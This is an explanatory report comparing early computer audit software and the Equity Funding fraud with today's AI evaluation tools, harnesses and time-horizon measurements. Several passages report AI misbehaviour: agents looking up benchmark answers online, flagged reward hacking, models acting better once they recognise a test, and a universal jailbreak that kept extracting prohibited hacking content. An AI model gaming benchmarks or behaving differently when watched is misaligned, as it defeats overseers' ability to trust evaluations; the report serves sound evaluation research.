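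Haskins & Sells, the firm that developed Auditape, audited the insurance subsidiary from 1968 to 1971. Robertson reports that the firm took the premium income shown in the accounts between the two companies as the best proof that the policyholders existed. Robertson doesn't mention whether the firm ran Auditape on the policy file, so the case is not a test of the software. But it shows that a firm with good software could still accept one of the client's records as evidence for another.

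The most useful check was to ask the policyholders. Auditors didn't usually do this, because extra policies normally add to an insurer's liabilities, which it has little reason to exaggerate. Reinsurance, however, gave Equity Funding a reason to record extra policies. One of its executives also forbade auditors to write to policyholders, saying it would "upset the salesmen". When auditors finally telephoned a suspicious group in the last week of March 1973, they reached 35 people, and only six confirmed having the policies listed.

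An earlier check had failed because the people who answered were not independent. While reviewing the policies for one of the reinsurers, Peat, Marwick, Mitchell wrote to the salesmen who had supposedly sold 66 of them. Forty-nine confirmed the sales. One participant in the fraud had the impression that the company had told its branches to confirm the requests and return them.

After the collapse, Touche Ross took control of the company's computer files before using its own software on them. The auditors duplicated files as people requested them, and the company's data-processing staff had to ask the auditors for any file they needed. A team of about eight then used a program developed from STRATA, the firm's generalized package, to prepare letters about every policy on the books. Planning took about a month, and the follow-up took two or three more. Many people with genuine policies never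 replied, but the answers broadly supported how the investigators had already sorted real policies from fake ones with help from former employees.

Touche Ross' manual *Computer Controls and Audit*, reissued in September 1973, explained that generalized software let auditors extract information from computer files "at will", so a lack of printouts didn't destroy the audit trail. Auditors could indeed extract the information, but at Equity Funding the same firm had to do a significant amount of extra work to establish whether the $43 million loan file was complete.

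The AICPA committee concluded that ordinary procedures, properly applied, would have given reasonable assurance of detecting the fraud, and that auditors didn't need to know computer techniques to find it. It recommended no new standards for computer records, only attention to confirming policies and to dealings between related companies. The conclusion was convenient for a professional body, since it blamed how auditors had applied the standards rather than the standards themselves. The false loans support the conclusion, because comparing them with detailed records would have exposed them. The committee conceded that ordinary checks might have missed some other false assets, such as money supposedly owed by foreign companies that Equity Funding secretly controlled.

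### When GAO copied the agency's routines

GAO had run into a more practical limit of ready-made software in 1969, when it audited the Federal Housing Administration's insurance operations. The volume of transactions there had limited what GAO's staff could check by hand. According to GAO's *From Auditape to Computer Assisted Audit Techniques* (1976), the auditors used Auditape on duplicate tapes from the agency's system for homes it had acquired. But Auditape wasn't compatible with the agency's computer, so GAO began to write its own programs.

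GAO's staff thoroughly analysed accounting routines in the agency's program and then used them in their own. If the agency's routine left one kind of repair bill out of the cost of a house and GAO's staff missed the omission, both programs would leave out the same bills and their totals would agree. The agreement would show that the agency's computer had followed the routine, but not that the routine was right.

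GAO could still use the copied routines to detect an altered balance or the use of a different version of the program, and studying the routines closely was itself a way of auditing them. Writing the calculations from the accounting rules alone would have made GAO more independent, but if the results had then differed, it would have had to work out which side had misread the rules. An AI evaluator that builds its harness from the developer's code makes a similar trade-off between independence and ease of explaining different results.

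As its staff learned more about computers, GAO wrote further programs to retrieve, check, sample and summarise records. These let auditors widen the audit and meet some objectives that they could not meet manually.

### From accounting firms to software companies

By 1977 auditors could choose from many packages. The National Bureau of Standards described seven of the most popular, and only one of these, Auditape, came from an accounting firm.

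| Package | Maker | First available | Users or installations | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditape | Haskins & Sells, accounting firm | 1965, inside the firm | About 600 users | $100–$1,200 a year |
| SCORE | Informatics, software company | 1969 | Over 400 | About $18,000 |
| Easytrieve | Pansophic Systems, software company | 1969 | Over 750 | $12,500 |
| EDP-Auditor | Cullinane, software company | 1970 | Over 400 | $14,400 |
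| DYL 260 | Dylakor, software company | 1973 | Over 600 | $8,450 |
| HEWCAS | Department of Health, Education and Welfare | 1973 | At least five federal bodies | $800 |
| Mark IV/Auditor | Informatics, software company | 1976 | Over 1,000 for the basic Mark IV | $12,000–$37,000, plus $3,700 for the audit routines |

The figures don't show how many outside auditors used these products. Mark IV and EDP-Auditor were each a general reporting system with a library of audit routines added, and a company could use such a system for its own reports. The Bureau also based its selection on a study by the Institute of Internal Auditors, which may explain why it left out packages such as STRATA that accounting firms had built for themselves.

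Some of the newer packages eased the problem GAO had met. HEWCAS and SCORE generated COBOL programs that auditors could run on several manufacturers' machines. Auditape's versions were for IBM and Honeywell computers, and the older versions needed the whole machine while they ran.

Buying a package also changed whom the auditor had to trust. A software company had no stake in any one client's accounts, and hundreds of users could notice a faulty routine. But the auditor still had to describe the client's file correctly and often ran the package on the client's computer.

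Two products with roots in Canada later dominated the field. ACL grew out of the work of Hart Will, a professor at the University of British Columbia, and IDEA began at the Office of the Auditor General of Canada. Lanza (1998), in *Take My Manual Audit, Please*, called them the two leading packages. With either one, an auditor could check every purchase order over $10,000 for the finance chief's approval, or compare suppliers' addresses with employees' to look for staff who were paying themselves.

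Many auditors were slow to change their methods, even after Equity Funding. In November 1973 Flory and Cooper sent 500 accounting firms and practitioners a questionnaire asking whether the case had changed their approach to computer-based accounts. Of the 105 that gave usable answers, 42% had exchanged informal suggestions and 23% were waiting for the lawsuits to end. Only 3%, about three of them, had made formal changes. Flory and Cooper didn't ask how many already used audit software, and the results are only a rough guide because just 21% of those surveyed gave usable answers.

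Twenty-five years later, Lanza reported that auditors still generally printed out a client's electronic records and checked them on paper. Lanza gave no figures and, as someone who trained accountants to use ACL and IDEA for a living, had some reason to stress how much remained to be done. In the 1960s auditors had good reason to hesitate, because some programs took more hours than the manual work they replaced. By 1998 Lanza thought the hardest step was deciding to try the software at all.

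### What auditors must now do with a client's data

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of public companies in the United States. Under its audit evidence standard, AS 1105, evidence is generally more reliable when the auditor obtains it directly rather than indirectly, and when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company rather than from the company alone. The standard doesn't require auditors to write or own their software.

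A client's file is therefore still information produced by the company, even when the auditor analyses it with ACL. The auditor has to test either the file's accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over them, and also judge whether the file is precise and detailed enough for the purpose. Equity Funding's printout had no names and only part of each account number, so the auditors should have rejected it for lack of detail before checking the total.

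In June 2024 the PCAOB adopted amendments on the use of technology to analyse electronic information. They apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. One change concerns records, such as bank data, that a company receives from outsiders and passes to the auditor electronically. The auditor must understand where the records came from and how the company handled them, and then either test whether the company changed them or test its controls over receiving, keeping and processing them. An auditor who gets the records straight from the bank, as the insurance examiners did in Chicago, doesn't have to check what the company did to them.

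## What tools have independent AI evaluators built?

In the 1990s, an auditor using ACL or IDEA described the client's file, chose tests, and ran routines that someone else had written. Many AI evaluators now work in much the same way. Much of the code they share is part of Inspect, the open-source framework that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2024. Allaire's *Case Study* (2024) describes Inspect's purpose as building common infrastructure for safety testing, particularly in the public sector. J.J. Allaire, who led the work at the institute, had previously worked on RStudio, a program popular among statisticians.

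### How an Inspect test fits together

An Inspect test is a short Python program called a task. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Tutorial*, a task joins a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a list of samples, each with an instruction for the model and usually the right answer. The solver turns the instruction into an answer. It can be a single request to the model or an agent that uses tools over many turns, so the harness goes here. The scorer grades the answer. If the model will run commands, the task also specifies a sandbox.

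Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether models can find a password buried in a set of notes, and has a file of 50 such puzzles. Leaving out the lines that load Inspect itself, the whole test could look like this:

```python
def record_to_sample(record):
    return Sample(
        input=record["puzzle"],
        target=record["password"],
        files={"notes.txt": record["notes"]},
    )

@task
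def find_password():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("puzzles.json", sample_fields=record_to_sample),
        solver=react(tools=[bash()], attempts=3),
        scorer=includes(),
        sandbox="docker",
        message_limit=30,
    )
```

The upper block specifies which part of each record is the instruction, which is the right answer, and which text Inspect should copy into the sandbox. The lower block assembles the test. When the run starts, Inspect opens a separate container for each puzzle and sends the model the instruction. `react()` supplies the loop between the model and the sandbox, and the `bash()` tool runs the model's commands. The model can submit up to three answers, and Inspect stops the run after 30 messages.

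The `includes()` scorer passes an answer if the right password appears anywhere in it. A model that submitted the entire notes file would pass, so a careful evaluator would write a stricter scorer.

The evaluator names the model in the command that starts the run, not in this program, so the same program can run with `--model openai/gpt-6-sol` and then with `--model anthropic/claude-sonnet-4-6`. Inspect has an adapter for each developer's service that converts the request into the format the service requires. The framework's home page, the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, gives commands for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral, and evaluators can also run models with public weights on their own machines. A single command can run a whole set of tasks on several models and resume after a crash.

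The solver is just as easy to change. If the evaluator replaces `react()` with `claude_code()` or `codex_cli()`, the developer's own coding agent attempts the same puzzles in the same sandbox, and the same scorer grades the results. Another option lets a person do the task, which gives a human result to compare with the model's.

Some answers vary too much for a program to check by matching text, so Inspect also has scorers that use a model to grade them. The standard one uses the model under test unless the evaluator names a different grader. An evaluator who overlooked this default would have the developer's model grading its own answers, even in a test the evaluator owned.

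Every run produces a log, which the evaluator can read in a browser or turn into a table with one row per sample. Add-on programs called scanners use a second model to answer a question about each transcript, such as whether the tested model refused to help.

### What Inspect has in common with Auditape

Like Auditape, Inspect applies general routines to a file that the user describes, and the upper block of the example serves the same purpose as Auditape's form. Auditape's checklist limited what auditors could ask for, whereas Inspect's users can write any solver, scorer or tool they like, though they need to know some Python. They can also read the framework's source code, while few auditors could have checked Auditape's machine-language routines.

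Evaluators can also use ready-made tests. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* introduced a public collection of dozens of them, which the institute built with the non-profit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. Arcadia Impact now runs the collection. In a request for $50,000 to keep it going between funders, Arcadia Impact listed METR, the research organisation RAND and the British and American government institutes among the collection's users.

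### METR's platform and its two harnesses

METR had built its own platform, Vivaria, in 2023, before Inspect was available. It used Vivaria for its original time-horizon measurements. To estimate a model's horizon, METR fits a curve of this form to the model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the predicted chance of success is 80% on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

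METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work behind each time-horizon estimate. Staff first try the model on a small development set of tasks to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, because tuning the harness on the scored tasks could inflate its results. Programs flag possible reward hacking, and several people review the flagged runs. The thousand or so runs should take about a day, but software breaks and tasks need repair, and the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

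METR uses two harnesses for most of these measurements. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model takes an action, receives the result and takes another. In Triframe, one call to the model suggests a strategy before every action. Several more calls then propose actions, others rate the proposals, and Triframe carries out only the highest-rated one.

If a program crashes, for instance, a ReAct agent might immediately edit a suspicious line and rerun the program. In Triframe, the adviser might recommend finding the cause first, and the raters would compare an immediate edit with a command that prints the error. The extra calls make each step more expensive, but they let the model discard a bad idea before acting on it.

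In preliminary measurements, METR found that Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with the ReAct harness and GPT-5 with Triframe. It also tried the developers' own harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, but found no clear advantage. Inspect makes it easy to run every model through the same harness, but doing so can favor some models over others.

### Moving to Inspect without losing the old figures

When METR moved from Vivaria to Inspect in January 2026, it also added 73 tasks and removed 15, which took the total from 170 to 228, and revised another 53. GPT-5's measured time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes in the new version, Time Horizon 1.1. It would take further tests to tell how much of the increase came from the tasks and how much from the platform.

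METR (2026) therefore ran five models on the old tasks on both platforms, and three of them on the new tasks on both. The estimated horizons, in minutes, were:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | not tested | not tested |
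| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not tested | not tested |

For o3, changing the platform moved the estimate by 16 minutes on the old tasks and 3 minutes on the new ones. Changing the tasks moved it by 22 minutes on Vivaria and 41 minutes on Inspect. METR concluded that most of the changes came from the tasks and random variation, and a relatively small share from the platform.

The platform still had some effect. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 succeeded significantly more often on Vivaria, and METR suspects that the harness and prompts it used there suited them slightly better. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate was a third higher on Inspect, but this may be chance because the margins of error were so wide (71 to 437 minutes on Inspect).

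METR re-tested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and some of the oldest would have needed a substantially different harness. The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time of the time horizon, from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different mix of difficulty, so without models tested on both versions, a reader comparing old figures with new ones could have mistaken a change of tasks for faster progress.

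The new tasks soon became too easy for models as well. In May 2026 METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it updated its measurements with tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

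The November work also included tasks whose answers a program can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Tests like these will need expert judgement even with a better harness or platform, and an evaluator has a limited number of experts.

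### A leaderboard that compares harnesses

University researchers have also built shared infrastructure. A team led from Princeton set up the Holistic Agent Leaderboard because published scores were hard to compare. It chose nine benchmarks and nine models, and found that earlier work had used the same harness to test four or more of the models on only two of the benchmarks.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes software that keeps the harness separate from the benchmark. A harness needs to provide only one function, which takes a task and returns the answers. The leaderboard's software sets up hundreds of rented cloud machines, runs the tasks in parallel, and records every request to the model and its cost. Testing that used to take weeks now takes hours. The team's 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each.

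Recording cost changes some comparisons between models. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini 27%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. The team also found that setting models to reason for longer lowered their accuracy in most of its comparisons, which would be easy to miss in a table that lists each model once.

The runs produced 2.5 billion tokens of logs, which would take a person decades to read. For four of the benchmarks, the team used Docent, a tool from the non-profit research lab Transluce that uses language models to summarise, group and search transcripts. Like Auditape, Docent helps its user find odd entries in a large set of records, but these records come from the evaluator's own tests rather than the developer's files.

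The search found agents that had looked for the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, and agents that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. A score alone would not have shown the cheating and might not have penalised the booking error.

The team also found faults in the tests. One benchmark's instructions were not to guess, so Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld uncertain answers that were correct. After paying for runs of a customer-service benchmark, the team discovered that a harness had leaked test data to the agents, and it discarded those results. In October 2025, the team wrote that it planned to maintain the leaderboard for two more years, adding benchmarks and newer models.

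### Petri, a tool that began inside a developer

Some tools that independent evaluators use come from the companies they test. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, grew out of the company's fellowship programme for researchers. It is used to test models for troubling behaviour such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests, and Anthropic has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute used an early version in its tests of Sonnet 4.5, and later made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

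Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the manual for the current version, describes a test with models in three roles. The evaluator starts with a "seed", a short description of a situation, such as a user in a manic episode who wants encouragement. One model, the auditor, invents the user and the setting, talks to the model under test for up to 30 turns, and makes up the results of any tools that model tries to use. If the conversation is unproductive, the auditor can go back and try a different approach. A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on as many as 38 dimensions and cites the messages that support each score.

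This saves the evaluator from building each environment by hand, but the invented environments can look unrealistic. METR's *Notes* for November 2026 summarise a study of 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability, which found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something looks fake. A model that recognises a test of its behaviour may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced measures to make the scenarios more realistic. An add-on to version 3 can run them with the instructions and harness that the developer uses in its real product, so the most realistic test may need material that only the developer has.

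Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, with version 3, so that people would see Petri's results as neutral. Meridian maintains Petri with the UK institute's red team (the staff who attack systems to find weaknesses). Meridian also wrote Scout, the program that runs Inspect's scanners. Anthropic describes Inspect as another of Meridian's tools, although the release record *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) still listed the UK institute as author in May.

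Since the handover, Anthropic no longer decides what goes into Petri. The evaluator has to choose the auditor and judge models for every run. An example in Meridian's manual uses Claude models for both roles and tests an OpenAI model. If an evaluator kept those settings to test Claude, Anthropic's models would both write the test and judge the results.

### Which layers outsiders can now supply

A new evaluator can get a harness, a sandbox, scorers for checkable answers and a log reader for free, and can inspect the code of most of them. Outsiders can also check some of METR's analysis, because METR publishes its data and code. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore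 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) examined data on how long people took to complete METR's tasks in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR had averaged only the successful attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raised the models' time horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But the blogger couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time, and asked METR for the data.

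Evaluators' tasks are weaker than their other tools, especially the long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the times for the other 26 were estimates. Long tasks are expensive to write and time, and evaluators need the most of them to test the fastest-improving models.

Tools are also unevenly supplied across the wider field of AI auditing, which includes work on discrimination and other harms from systems already in use. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 people who carry out such audits and reviewed roughly 400 tools. They found many tools for setting standards and measuring performance, but far fewer for discovering harms or getting anyone to act on the findings. They call for shared infrastructure and standards for communicating results, as well as new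 tools. Inspect and the leaderboard would belong to the well-supplied category, since both help an evaluator who already knows what to test.

Free software doesn't provide computing power or access to models. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied 12 African evaluation projects. They found that teams who designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, data, funding and model access behind them were at most partly independent. They saw a similar division of work in three joint exercises by government AI institutes. For a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks and tools on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model.

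## Does the developer's harness bring out more than an evaluator's own?

An evaluator using Inspect can replace its plain loop with the developer's coding agent by changing one line of a test. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least one baseline in Codex, its coding agent, because customers are likely to use its models that way.

A model might finish a long task in a harness that retries failed steps but never finish it in a simpler one. If an evaluator used only the simpler harness and reported that the model lacked a dangerous ability, the developer might release the model without the safeguards it needs. This mistake is usually called under-elicitation, a failure to draw out what a model can do.

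OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that a harness which discards a model's private reasoning puts the model in conditions that did not occur in its training. OpenAI trains its models to write this reasoning before they act, and keeps it in the conversation for later steps.

The playbook does not recommend Codex for every test. It distinguishes three kinds of claim, each with its own requirements:

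| Claim | Harness OpenAI recommends | What the evaluator should report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model can do tasks of this kind | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would have | The setup, the budget, the cost, and why the setup is a fair stand-in for real use |
| Comparison: one model outperforms another | One shared harness, or a fixed set chosen beforehand, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | The shared conditions and their known limits |
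| Safeguards: the model's protections hold against an attack | Whatever gives the strongest credible attack by the kind of adversary in question | The method of attack, the safeguards in place, the harness and the effort allowed |

The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.5 illustrates the last row. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that got prohibited hacking content out of the model across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to write their own harness for the attack, which inserted the pattern into the conversation and kept it there through later turns and refusals.

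OpenAI accepts METR's fixed harnesses as appropriate for comparisons. It also suggests using the open-source version of Codex as a shared harness for coding agents from different companies. This seems a weaker idea than the baseline, because OpenAI optimised Codex for its own models.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

Critics had already made a version of OpenAI's argument to METR. Anthropic and OpenAI had worked hard to make Claude Code and Codex good at software engineering, while METR was measuring time horizons with ReAct and Triframe, which it had not optimised for any family of models. If the developers' harnesses were much better, METR's published horizons were too short.

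In February 2026 METR replied with a direct comparison. It had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, using whichever of its own harnesses seemed to suit each model better. It then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on the same tasks. Codex is a simple loop much like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code can also start helper agents to search through code or plan the next steps. Both give the model far longer instructions than METR's harnesses do, including advice to keep a to-do list.

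METR made small changes so the products would work in its tests, such as telling the agent how much of its token budget it had used. It also read the transcripts of tasks on which a product did much worse than METR's own harness, in case the connection between them was faulty. METR rescored some correct answers that had failed only because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

METR tested whether the remaining differences were more than luck with a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the results and recalculates the time horizon for each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The second result leans towards METR's harness, Triframe, but neither difference was statistically significant. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had also shown no major gain from the developers' harnesses.

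A possible reason, judging from the transcripts, is that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the work as it goes, but METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs with a short report offering to do more if the user wanted. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan to the end, found that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In a task that allowed only a few queries to a function, it used most of them in a script that never printed the answers.

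METR admits its connections to the two products were still rough, and thinks extra prompting against giving up early might have helped them moderately. It didn't test GPT-5-Codex, which might suit Codex better than plain GPT-5 does, though it doubts that this model would have doubled the time horizon. Time horizon estimates have wide margins of error, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest advantage. But it is good evidence against the strong form of the criticism, that the harness made METR's figures several times too low. METR now includes Claude Code and Codex among the harnesses its staff can choose for a new model after trying it on the development tasks.

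### Newer models, with a control for luck

Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are now several generations old. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and six from Chinese developers. They ran each one in Claude Code, the open-source product OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software.

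They also reran many of the same combinations unchanged, which earlier comparisons had rarely done. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun typically changed 13% of outcomes, as did switching to a different harness. Switching to a different model changed 26%. Most of the changes cancelled out, so pass rates moved less. No harness led consistently across the seven models.

Opus 5.5 is the best test of whether a developer's harness has a special advantage, because Anthropic makes both the model and Claude Code. On the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Code passed 36, 37 and 36 in three runs, compared with 37 for mini-SWE-agent and 38 for OpenCode. On 391 of the easier tasks, Claude Code passed 95.1%, mini-SWE-agent 93.1% and OpenCode 93.4%. Claude Code's true lead on those easier tasks is probably between 0 and 4 points, and the measured lead was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.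 A lead of that size may matter to a company selling a coding product, but it would seldom change a conclusion about whether a model can do dangerous work. DeepSeek's own harness did no better than the other three when running one of DeepSeek's models.

The study did find a few large effects. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B. In 34 attempts, the model's reply hit the maximum length and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, didn't ask it to continue. All but one of those attempts failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, however, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 23. An evaluator therefore can't assume that one harness will be best for every model.

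None of the seven models came from OpenAI, so the study doesn't test Codex. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) partly fills this gap by comparing three harnesses on long AI research tasks, using Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7-Code. Each model ran in Claude Code, in its own developer's harness and in OpenCode. Each model's best score from three attempts differed by at most 0.035 between harnesses, and the models ranked in the same order in every harness.

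Averages over the three attempts varied more. Moving GPT-5.5 from Claude Code to Codex raised its average by 0.019, and moving it to the neutral OpenCode raised it by 0.014. For Kimi the gains were 0.055 in its own harness and 0.046 in OpenCode. Most of the benefit therefore came from leaving another company's harness rather than from using the developer's own. If this holds more widely, evaluators comparing companies have a reason not to use Claude Code or Codex as the shared harness. *ResearchGym* (2026), another benchmark of AI research, also found similar overall performance in Claude Code, Codex and its own harness, though it reports that comparison for only two tasks.

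### A game in which memory decided the score

The strongest evidence for OpenAI's side comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games presented without rules or a stated goal. A model must work out how each game works by playing it, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gave every model the same deliberately plain harness.

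GPT-5.6 Sol did badly in that harness, and OpenAI looked into why. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so before every move the model had to work out the game again from a record of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part.

OpenAI then turned on two settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. One keeps the model's reasoning from step to step. The other, called compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

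ARC Prize replied that its official scores avoid settings specific to one provider so that the comparison is fair, as The Decoder reported. But when GPT-6 Astra came out in September, it tested the model both ways. The standard harness now let the model carry forward notes that it chose to keep. A second harness, the "provider adapter", retained the reasoning and used compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

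| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap between scores with the adapter and in the standard harness runs from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. ARC Prize gives no margins of error, but chance could hardly produce differences this large at all six settings. Extra spending can't explain them either, because runs with the adapter cost less at every setting, about $17,000 to $23,000 compared with about $26,000 to $50,000 in the standard harness. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the standard harness, according to the ARC Prize announcement quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

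These results support using the developer's settings, which an evaluator can do in its own harness. They don't show that the developer's harness is better, because the adapter is not Codex. It belongs to ARC Prize, which publishes the code, and it connects to memory features that OpenAI offers to any paying programmer.

Outsiders also got a higher score from GPT-5.6 Sol than OpenAI had. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness called Schema, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and uses the program to plan. With Schema the model scored 95.35% on the public games, 57 points more than with OpenAI's two settings. Some of that margin came from rerunning any game that scored below 80, this time at a higher reasoning effort, and keeping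 the better result. Schema also suits games with fixed rules, and might do little for an agent looking for a fault in a large program.

When a benchmark has two harnesses, people can easily compare scores from different ones. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column, a rise of 92 points in under two months. But the GPT-5.6 score comes from the standard harness and the GPT-6 score from the adapter. On the standard harness GPT-6 scored 62.7%, a rise of about 55 points, so the change of harness accounts for roughly 40% of the apparent jump. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's use of the 99.9% score. Its headline goes too far, though, because the 62.7% score was also a record.

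### Why the results differ

How the harness handles memory probably explains most of the contrast between METR's test and ARC Prize's. A coding agent leaves much of its progress in the files it has edited, which it can reread. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the model's understanding of the rules existed only in its reasoning and notes, so a harness that discarded the reasoning lost most of what the model had learned.

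Task length matters for the same reason. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once, and short tasks may never reach it. OpenAI reports that, on its cyber ranges (simulated networks for a model to attack), GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction to keep relevant information as the interaction grew longer. In Liu and Han's study, mini-SWE-agent had no way to shorten the history, and 11 of 45 attempts by Qwen3.8-27B ran out of space in the context window. Most of those were on tasks that the model also failed in the other harnesses, so the missing feature made little difference. It could matter more on tasks that take people days. METR's finding about two models with time horizons of a few hours may therefore not hold for their successors.

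Training on particular tools can also make a model depend on them. *DCAS* (2026) examined coding models fine-tuned (given extra training) in a single harness. Each one did worse in at least one other harness, and their scores varied much more between harnesses than before fine-tuning. Liu and Han put the largest loss in that work at 29 points.

Anthropic's large general models show little sign of this dependence. Removing either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code left Claude Opus 5 within one task of its usual score on the 45 hardest tasks. OpenAI's point about training is plausible, but the effect seems to depend on how narrow the training was. An evaluator would have to test each model for it.

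Weaker models may depend more on the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, collected published scores on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and part of that gap may come from differences between the two models. But scores also bunch together as a benchmark becomes easy, so the narrower range doesn't prove that harnesses no longer matter on harder tasks.

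The effort put into connecting a harness to a test can matter more than the choice of harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% on a benchmark when minimally connected to it and 73.4% when fully connected. An evaluator that connected Codex hastily could get less out of a model than it would with a plain loop that its staff understood well.

OpenAI's remaining example is from CORE-Bench, where the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found that changing the harness to Claude Code altered both the score and the cost. Opus 4.5 gained 53 points on that benchmark, but the scoring changed as well as the harness, so the gain doesn't show how much the harness matters.

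### The budget is a separate choice

An evaluator with an excellent harness can still stop the model too soon. The UK AI Security Institute's gain of up to 59% in its hacking test came from raising the token limit tenfold, not from anyone's harness.

METR checked for this problem in its comparison. With a budget of 8 million tokens, Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by the end, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million. The time horizon barely changed, so a shortage of tokens probably wasn't limiting Claude Code's results. METR's tasks may give a model less use for extra tokens than an attack on a network, in which it can keep trying new routes.

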